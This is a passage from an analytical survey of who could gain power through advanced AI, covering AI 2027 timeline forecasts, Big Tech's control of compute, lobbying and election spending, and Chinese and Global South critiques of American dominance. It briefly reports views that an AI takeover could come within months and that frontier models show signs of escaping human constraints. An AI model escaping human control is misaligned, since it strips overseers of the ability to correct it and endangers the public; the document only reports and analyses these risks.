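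Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that runaway self-improvement, the mechanism that concentrates control in these scenarios, isn't imminent. Without it, OpenBrain's rivals might stay only months behind, and no committee would have a monopoly. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on one. He has a point about human power grabs, since the president's route to power that Davidson describes doesn't require any company to have a huge lead.

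*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, depends less on a single plot because it has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control its development. This makes it easier to see which conclusions depend on a dominant actor, but the ten endings are not a set of probabilities. RAND has also moved away from planning around a single future. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, its new strategy advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

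### The November 2026 forecast

Progress at first fell behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the two later revised to 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their timelines then shortened. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

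The larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Once such an AI exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

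Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. This speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so these dates could easily move again.

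The new forecast changes who would probably be in office. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, which was sooner than his colleagues expected. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so there was roughly an even chance that the next president would be in charge. If the researcher arrives in 2027, Trump will be president, just as the sitting president was in the original story. Ranking offices makes sense when timelines are long, because nobody knows who will hold them, but a ranking that ignores intent is less useful when timelines are short, because the character and conduct of the person in office matter more.

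Who leads China depends less on the date, since no term limit forces Xi Jinping to leave. Relations between the two leaders already differ from the story, in which Chinese proposals for arms control lead nowhere. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that, after meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting gives few details, so the agreement may not amount to much.

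A short timeline also favours the companies that are ahead today, because their competitors have less time to catch up. METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, and it makes Anthropic a more plausible real-life OpenBrain than it was in 2025. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. An early breakthrough could therefore leave competitors that don't steal further behind without giving the United States a secure lead over China.

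The forecast doesn't change how the scenario ranks humans and AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and it also includes the views of many sceptics. Lifland and colleagues stress that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher with human aims. If they are right, what the people in charge in 2027 would do with control may matter less than whether they slow down in time to keep it.

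## Studies of corporate power and technology oligarchs

Another group of writers, mostly economists, social scientists and journalists, worry about the power that large technology companies and their owners already have, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to foresee who would control AI that nobody had yet built. Brennan and colleagues say their case against the AI industry holds "whether or not the technology even works well", while Forethought's threat models mostly depend on AI good enough to replace soldiers.

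Brennan and colleagues added that AI often doesn't work well, a claim that has become much less accurate since June 2025. Their argument about power doesn't depend on that claim, since better AI should make its owners more powerful. They treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, largely as a sales pitch. They note that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could create $100 billion in profits. Their implied ranking depends on what companies control today and how little anyone can hold them to account, with almost no weight on a sudden seizure of power.

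### From chips to political influence

Studies of corporate power over AI usually start with the hardware that AI runs on. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market for making chips that other companies design, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A different research firm put its share at 75% in the third quarter, according to Voltgrid News's *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power.

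TSMC has a larger share of its market than any cloud company has of its own, yet writers on corporate power rarely name it as a threat. It sells to a few chip designers and has no direct power over the public. Market share alone doesn't determine who ranks first. Brennan and colleagues worry most about companies that also own the data centres, the data and the products through which people use AI.

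Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs give a figure of more than two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure because Meta also owns many chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power and depend almost entirely on these five companies for it, according to Epoch AI.

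Brennan and colleagues use Microsoft's early deal with OpenAI to show how renting computing power turns into dependence. Microsoft supplied computing power at a fraction of the usual cost, and in return OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and to share its future revenue. By 2025 the arrangement was no longer exclusive, but Microsoft still had a right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and access to its technology. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, whose board could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced systems. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, was in a weaker position because almost all its business came from large technology companies, such as Microsoft, with which it was trying to compete.

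Control of distribution could protect these companies even if AI models became cheap and plentiful. Microsoft can add AI to office software, Google to search, Meta to advertising and Apple to phones. After DeepSeek released its cheaply trained model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. This suggests that investors expected cheap AI to help companies that already had customers. Brennan and colleagues see OpenAI's later offer to buy Google's Chrome browser as a sign that even a famous AI company needs distribution channels owned by others.

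The cost of catching up keeps rising. Large technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres in 2024, according to Brennan and colleagues, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion, including non-AI spending such as Amazon's warehouses.

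Governments compete for this investment. At least 32 American states offer incentives for data centres, and Indiana exempts them from sales tax on electricity for up to 50 years. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would spend $492.6 million a year on electricity. At Indiana's 7% tax rate, the exemption would cost the state about $34.5 million a year, or about $1.7 billion over 50 years. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle could use twice as much electricity.

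These tax breaks show that companies can make states compete for their investment, as a car manufacturer can when choosing a factory site, but that isn't quite the same as governments depending on those companies. Brennan and colleagues describe something closer to dependence when they warn that banks, hospitals and schools may all rely on one cloud provider, so that a single failure would disrupt all of them. A government would find it hard to punish such a provider without hurting itself.

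### Lobbying and elections

Shaleen Khanal, Hongzhou Zhang and Araz Taeihagh examined how large technology companies influence policy in "Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?", a peer-reviewed article in the January 2025 issue of *Policy and Society*. They used a standard model in which policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together. They argue that large technology companies affect all three, whereas ordinary lobbyists try to affect one or two, and that these companies also control the technology that the policy is about. Officials may need a company's help to understand what they are regulating.

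Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying between January and March 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Over the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, the Norwegian outlet Digi.no reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Stan found in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) that Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia by the second quarter.

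Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). At that rate, it would spend about $1 on lobbying for every $6,000 of capital spending this year. Such a small ratio could mean that influence is cheap, or that these companies get most of their influence in other ways. The lobbying may also be a sign that they feel threatened. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) observes that the third-quarter increase came as both parties criticised the industry and stricter regulation looked more likely.

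Campaign spending is much larger. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the records of AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost. Bores, a New York legislator, had written a bill to regulate AI.

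An OpenAI executive and investors in the company provided much of the money for the Leading the Future network. The network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this routing broke federal disclosure rules. Johnson and Kimelman reported in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) that technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on California races that could affect AI regulation and data centres.

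### Companies, billionaires or an alliance with the state

Writers who agree on this mechanism blame different people for it. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao mainly blames companies. She compares them, in a passage published by the Whiting Foundation, to the European colonial empires, which seized resources, exploited labour and justified their pursuit of power by the need to compete with other empires. Her modern examples, according to Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, include Kenyan and Venezuelan workers who label data for AI systems, and developing countries whose natural resources the industry uses up. She also told Bianet that technology giants monopolise the production of knowledge. If companies pay most of the leading AI researchers, few independent experts are left to check the companies' claims.

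Hao told Tech Policy Press that she first saw the whole AI industry as one empire, but that her book treats each company as its own empire. She made the change because historical empires claimed moral superiority over their competitors. AI companies do something similar when they argue that they must reach AGI before a less responsible company does. The China-first strategists make the same argument about countries, and in both cases fear of a worse rival becomes a reason to give someone more power.

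Karen Hao overstates OpenAI's power when she says in TechCrunch's *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* that it has "already grown more powerful than pretty much any nation state". OpenAI can influence what hundreds of millions of people read, which most governments can't do outside their own borders. But unlike the colonial companies that ruled territory, it has no soldiers. It also can't tax or imprison anyone, and it has to obey the laws of the countries where it operates.

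In a peer-reviewed 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres focus on what AI's builders believe. They trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements have roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the attempt to build AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power, while its proponents use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper on a web page called *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in the field.

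Their paper offers evidence about intent, which the market figures don't provide. People who believe they are bringing about a utopia may feel entitled to overrule everyone else. But the origins of an idea are weak evidence of how its current followers will behave. Globaia, which published a guide to the paper, notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies and that not every follower holds every view. Some of the most detailed warnings about coups by AI executives also come from organisations with ties to effective altruism, including 80,000 Hours. And companies' hopes of enormous profits could explain much of the race without any ideology.

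In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think a small group of technology leaders, which they call a "vision oligarchy", now steers AI towards automation and surveillance. The group is able to do so partly because politicians and journalists admire successful founders and adopt their ideas. Acemoglu and Johnson reject the assumption that new technology eventually makes everyone richer. Medieval windmills mostly enriched the Church and landowners, and British workers gained little from the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Wages rose broadly only after workers had won unions and the vote, and after new machines had created new tasks for workers as well as replacing them.

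Acemoglu is concerned about power even though he expects AI to have modest economic effects. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (*Economic Policy*, 2025), he assumed that AI could affect 19.9% of work tasks, that using it would be profitable for 23% of those, and that it would cut their costs by 14.4%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity rise of only about 0.66% over ten years. After the advances of 2026, his implied estimate that AI will profitably take over less than 5% of tasks looks much too low. If AI replaces far more work than that, employees will lose the bargaining power that he says once forced owners to share the gains.

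Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that capitalism has given way to a system with a new ruling class. Its members, owners of "cloud capital" such as Jeff Bezos, collect rent from everyone who does business on their platforms. Apple, for instance, takes up to 30% of many purchases made through its app store. Users also work for these owners without pay whenever they post or search, because their activity trains the algorithms. Varoufakis thinks central banks paid for much of this by creating cheap money after the 2008 financial crisis.

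The feudal comparison is inexact. Feudal lords had political as well as economic power, including their own courts and armed men. Technology companies lack these, so we still need to ask whether their market power becomes political power. Evgeny Morozov objected to earlier versions of the theory in the *New Left Review* in 2022, arguing that technology companies still invest and compete as capitalists do. Their combined spending of $740 billion on new equipment this year supports his argument, because companies that could live comfortably on rent would have little reason to invest so much.

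Brennan and colleagues also write about "tech oligarchs", and accuse billionaires of buying newspapers and elections. But they call the US government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, because it pushed American companies ahead through investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate. On this view, neither side captured the other, because both benefit: the companies get money, land and lenient rules, while the government gets a lead over China and tools for its police, immigration officers and armed forces.

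| Authors | Main actor they blame | Remedy they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Hao | AI companies, each acting as an empire | Smaller AI projects that communities consent to |
| Gebru and Torres | Believers in AGI and the ideologies behind it | Systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | Technology leaders and their shared vision | Stronger unions, a tax on digital advertising, breaking up the largest companies |
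| Varoufakis | Owners of cloud platforms | Companies in which each employee has one share and one vote |
| Brennan and colleagues | Large technology companies, with government help | Strict rules, worker organising, breaking up the largest companies |

Whether a ranking lists individuals or companies changes who appears on it. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the company's power is also his. A ranking of billionaires would leave out Microsoft, the world's second-largest cloud company, because its ownership is widely spread and its board could dismiss its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Elon Musk controls a carmaker, a rocket company, a social network and an AI developer, and can use each to help the others, which a ranking of companies would not show.

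### Whether market power becomes political power

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave little support to the theory that technology money controls politics. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Its own role shows that AI money doesn't all support the same side. Bores's defeat isn't a simple case of the industry getting its way either, because part of the $21.3 million spent on his race supported him.

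Someone who fears corporate power could reply that companies don't need to win elections, because they mostly want legislators not to act. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores when he opposed the industry might quietly drop a bill, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write. Sledge found that the super PACs put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, so the November losses are weak evidence of what the rest of the money achieved. Even so, the theory can't be disproved if its supporters count victories as evidence of power and dismiss defeats as irrelevant. A fairer test would be whether governments adopt rules that the companies have fought hard and publicly, and keep them in force.

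Competition is the second difficulty. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) recorded a rise in the three largest cloud companies' combined market share from 61% to 63% over two years. The group's 2026 data, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), show that share falling slightly.

| Share of the world cloud market | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
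|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| The three together | 63% | About 61% |
| Size of the whole market | $107 billion | $168 billion |

SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI this year, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, as did Anthropic with 2%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half.

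These figures rule out a monopoly but are less reassuring about the concentration of power. The big three's share fell from 63% to 61% in a year, but their combined revenue rose from about $67 billion (of $107 billion) to about $102 billion (of $168 billion). Anthropic sells cloud services but rents most of its own computing power from larger companies. SpaceX is more independent, so its success eases concerns about a single dominant company, but it also adds to the power of the richest man in the world. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, also told Haranas that he expects the newcomers to struggle to make profits and the industry to consolidate.

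Brennan and colleagues were wrong to call AI a bubble with no profitable uses on the horizon. Google's quarterly cloud revenue has since more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion. Their prediction that the owners of cloud computing would be the main winners has been much more accurate.

Falling prices are a further reason to doubt that a few companies control AI, since monopolists usually raise prices. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. But the cost of staying at the frontier has risen, because the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and fewer organisations can now afford to build them.

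Low prices can also increase dependence. Brennan and colleagues cite Jevons's paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines led Victorian Britain to burn more coal. If cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it, the cloud companies sell more computing power and their customers find it harder to leave. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, even though its search engine has always been free. Low prices don't guarantee that anyone can refuse a company's terms, which is what matters for democracy.

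Governments can still coerce technology companies, which is the hardest fact for these studies to explain. Brennan and colleagues celebrated the US government's court victories over Google and its request that a judge force the sale of Chrome. But in September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale, partly because AI chatbots had given Google new competitors, and chose the milder remedy of making Google share some search data. Two months later another judge ruled that Meta wasn't an illegal monopoly.

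Neither ruling shows that the companies control the courts. Google had to fight for years and lost on the main question, and judges may have been right that the market had changed. But if AI transforms the economy in two years, a government that takes five years to discipline a company is a weak check on its power. Davidson's scenario of a chief executive whose company becomes too strong to break up depends on that delay.

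Executive pressure works faster than the courts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants the state to restrain the companies. A president who can threaten any AI company into obedience keeps it from becoming an independent power, but may then control its technology. Someone who blames only the companies should welcome that pressure, while Brennan and colleagues, who blame the companies' alliance with the state, would see the alliance getting closer.

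On the evidence so far, large technology companies have substantial political influence, though well short of control of a state. They can delay rules, win subsidies and seriously harm opponents, but they can't reliably choose who governs.

### Restricting access in the name of safety

Some people inside the industry think that efforts to make AI safe are concentrating power. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, made this case in July 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but he warns that fear of misuse is leading to a world in which a few private companies decide who can work with the best systems and what research they can do.

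Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the policy matters less than the company's assumption that it had the right to adopt it. He considers many leaders of the top AI companies thoughtful, but says that "good intentions are not a governance system". Forethought leaves motives out of its list for a similar reason, although it is worried about who might overthrow a government rather than who gets to do research.

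He also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because aviation and medicine improved when many people could look for mistakes. That is true of faults in a product, which everyone wants to fix, but it is less convincing for a model that could help design a pathogen, since a wider group of users would include more people who wanted to misuse it. Wide access makes it harder for one company to dominate but easier for a small group to cause a disaster.

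Konwinski favours openness within limits. He proposes a research commons in which universities, companies, governments and charities would pay for enough computing power to let independent scientists work near the frontier. Safety researchers could then study powerful systems without joining the companies that sell them. Money is the obvious obstacle, since Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle at about $35 billion. Konwinski concedes that a commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

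His historical model is the internet, which grew on open standards that no company owned because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee chose to keep them open. But the same history can support the opposite conclusion, since Google, Amazon and Meta built their dominance on those standards. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a similar point about AI in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that publishing a model does little to spread power when a few companies still own the computing power, the data and the main software tools that developers use.

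A commons with its own data centres would avoid part of this objection, but it would do little about distribution. A university team could build an excellent model and still need Microsoft, Google or Apple to reach most people. Konwinski has a stake in the outcome, because companies like Databricks benefit when they can build on models that nobody else controls. Brennan and colleagues share his distrust of the leading companies but want society to reject the pursuit of ever larger AI models, whereas he wants more people to be able to take part in it.

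## Chinese and Global South analyses of American power

Konwinski wants more scientists to be able to build powerful AI, but most governments have a more basic problem. Their banks, hospitals and ministries will depend on AI that foreign companies built and can withdraw. Writers in China and the global South (loosely, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) tend to rank actors by how hard it is for others to refuse their technology. Form of government matters much less to them than to Amodei, who ranks the Chinese Communist Party first. They rank the United States first, although some also worry about Chinese companies for the same reason.

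Chinese officials write to win support for state policy. Chinese scholars work under censorship, and many advise the government, but they have more room than officials to go into detail, including about the drawbacks of Chinese technology.

### Official Chinese complaints

In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), which China Daily reprinted, China's Foreign Ministry accuses the United States of using "monopoly power, suppression measures and technology restrictions" to hold other countries back. Its main historical example is Japan. The ministry says that in the 1980s Washington opened a trade investigation, threatened to label Japan an unfair trader and imposed retaliatory tariffs. It says these measures forced Japan into a semiconductor agreement, and that Japanese chipmakers' market share fell from 50% to 10%. The ministry says the United States is treating Huawei the same way, and counts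 more than 1,000 Chinese companies on American sanction lists. It mentions AI only once, in a list of technologies under American controls.

Japan is a good example because it was a democracy and an American ally, and neither protected it. But its decline took decades, and competition from South Korea and Taiwan explains much of it. The case is better evidence that the United States will use such power against an ally than of how effective that power is.

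Premier Li Qiang applied the complaint to AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Cyprus Mail (2025), his warning was that a handful of states and firms might turn the technology into an "exclusive game". The obstacles he named included too few AI chips and barriers to exchanging talent. He didn't name the United States, but most listeners probably understood that he meant it. He spoke days after President Trump unveiled plans to slash regulation, as Sobhan (2025) noted in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*.

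China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in 2025. None of its 13 points names a country. The plan asks governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", help the global South build its own AI, respect national sovereignty and make the United Nations the main forum for AI governance. If it implies any ranking of likely misusers, those who can withhold the technology come first.

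In *Full text*, the official translation of his speech to the next year's conference, President Xi Jinping (2026) said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned against "creating new historical injustice". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", the usual Chinese description of American export controls. State media are blunter. After a senior US congressman called America the superhero of global AI and China the supervillain, Tang (2026) reversed the roles in a state newspaper article, *Who Is the Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?*, arguing that the United States keeps Chinese users away from its models and turns frontier AI into a weapon.

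American officials confirm part of this. The White House wants to shape the world's AI norms by staying ahead in technology, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Tang's other claim, that Chinese models are equally open to every country, may not stay true. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models too.

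China is also offering an alternative. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and promoted the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer, another of the specialists on DigiChina, sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance for Beijing to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". If she's right, China objects more to countries depending on the United States than to dependence in general.

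### The *Qiushi* essay

American power comes much further down the list in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) published in November in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. The essay begins with AI's ability to improve itself, which means that the technology keeps changing as governments try to regulate it. Dangers that cross borders are second, including fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict. The gap between rich and poor countries is third, and disagreement over values is fourth.

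Qing Yuan directly compares the severity of dangers once, among those that cross borders, and considers it most alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people didn't expect and even threaten human survival. The essay's implied ranking puts no human actor first, so it is closer to that of Kokotajlo and colleagues than to the Foreign Ministry's.

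Export controls come up only later, listed after slow negotiations, scattered forums and poor enforcement as a weakness in global governance. Qing Yuan blames the controls on "individual countries" and accuses the same countries of forming exclusive clubs. Eleven days later, the journal's website posted a shorter version, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), which keeps the four challenges but omits the complaint about export controls.

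The essay may order the problems to explain them rather than to rank them by importance, since self-improving AI makes the others harder to manage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks no outlet of such authority in China has used stronger language about existential risk, but jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Qing Yuan doesn't propose slowing AI down, and wants countries to start by cooperating on uncontroversial matters such as weather warnings and disaster relief.

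"Human control" is another ambiguous phrase. Arcesati notes on DigiChina that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A party that wants AI to stay under human control may therefore partly want to control it itself.

The essay's figures on inequality leave China's position unclear. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan says a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of AI venture capital. China, the second most powerful AI country, calls itself a developing country, so its models would belong to the remaining 13%, along with those of countries that have hardly any. Dividing the world into rich and poor therefore makes China look like one of the excluded countries.

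### Chinese scholars on dependence

Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the fullest definition of the "digital hegemony" that officials complain about. She defines it as a few countries using their advantages in technology, platforms, data, rules and public debate to dominate the global order. She calls the United States its "principal representative" in *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, published in English by Tracking People's Daily. The definition doesn't depend on how a country governs itself, so China could also qualify.

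Cai comes close to saying so in a paper with Guan Hang. *分化的南方* ("The Divided South") (Cai and Guan, 2026) describes four inequalities that limit what poorer countries can do. These countries lack data centres and chips, as well as capital and models of their own. They must adapt to rules from Europe, the United States and China. They have most influence in forums such as the UN General Assembly, whose decisions are not binding, and least in the bodies that set technical standards or control exports.

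Cai and Guan name both American and Chinese companies. Google has an AI research centre in Ghana, Microsoft is expanding its cloud in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia, and Huawei and Alibaba supply computing power across Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. All of them bring jobs and money, but their data standards and systems make it harder to switch to another supplier. Cai and Guan think these relationships may affect a poorer country's future more directly than any treaty, and they recommend contract terms that prevent lock-in, whoever the supplier is. They treat the Chinese government more favourably, describing its approach largely in its own terms, but they list dependence on Chinese technology among its risks.

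Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to China's Ministry of State Security. In a Fudan journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Li complains that developed countries and technology giants dominate AI governance and write rules in their own interest. But Li treats American companies and the American state as separate actors, and describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a conflict between national security and a company's autonomy and ethics. The example is telling because no Chinese company could safely fight its own military in public.

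Some Chinese scholars do not see American hegemony as the main problem. According to Yang's *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?*, Da Wei of Tsinghua University argues that the United States is dismantling its own hegemony and that China has neither the will nor the capacity to replace it. His university's security centre has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In the centre's essay collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the US", 2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, the contributors treat Washington mainly as a necessary partner.

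### Data colonialism and decolonial AI

Chinese officials borrow the language of historical injustice from critics of the technology industry outside China. Nick Couldry, a British sociologist, and Ulises Mejias, a Mexican-born media scholar, argued in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies now practise "data colonialism", taking data from human life as colonial powers once took land and labour. People agree to this by accepting terms of service they can't negotiate, and the companies use the data to build products that they sell back to the same people.

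Comparing data collection to colonialism has an obvious weakness, since colonial powers killed and enslaved people, while people still have their data after a company copies it. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing colonialism's economic role, not its violence. They are also less anti-American than some who cite them, because they identify two centres of data colonialism, the United States and China.

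In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that Western technology companies gain power over African societies by presenting their products as solutions to social problems. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map the continent's population from satellite images, which gave a foreign company authority over knowledge that governments and aid agencies would use. She adds that Nigeria imports about 90% of its software, which leaves little room for local products. She also holds some Africans responsible, criticising technology enthusiasts who talk of "mining" people for data.

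Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac examine how AI researchers work in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They point out that companies often test risky systems on people with little legal protection. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, for example, worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before it became notorious in Britain and the United States. They propose, among other remedies, giving affected communities a say in research and having researchers in rich countries learn from those elsewhere. They don't rank actors. Two of the three worked for Google's DeepMind, one of the companies with the power they describe.

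These works explain why consent is so important in later arguments. In their approach, a well-meaning company can still rank high as a threat if the people who depend on it never had a real choice. Because the approach includes little about intent, it is better at finding existing domination than at predicting who will seize power.

### Africa, Latin America and India since 2025

Three weeks before Li Qiang's warning, Brazil's President Lula gave a similar one at a BRICS summit. He argued that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool for the very rich to manipulate everyone else. The fear of exclusion is therefore shared outside China.

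African governments met in Kigali in April 2025 and proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Cai and Guan cite Stanford's estimate that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. At that rate, the African fund would equal about eleven weeks of private investment in American AI.

Money and rules are closely related in this argument. Cai and Guan write in the journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that African countries have welcomed the parts of UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation that promise training and technology, but have been more cautious about clauses that might restrict data flows. They also cite the "MANAV" vision, which India's government launched at the AI summit it hosted in 2026, as an attempt to offer an alternative to the American, European and Chinese models.

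In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India hadn't joined those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows how dependence on a foreign company can let that company enforce another power's policy inside a democracy that doesn't share it.

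In *The Compute Hierarchy*, written for the Emirati think tank TRENDS, Ereli (2026) explains why better access to chatbots wouldn't solve this. He distinguishes being able to use AI from being able to produce it. Only a few states and companies have the chips, data centres and electricity to produce AI, and everyone else uses it on the producers' terms.

Some countries that fear dependence still work with Washington. PBS reports that India and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. A government can dislike American dominance and still prefer a good position within it to being excluded or depending on China.

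### Whether others can refuse

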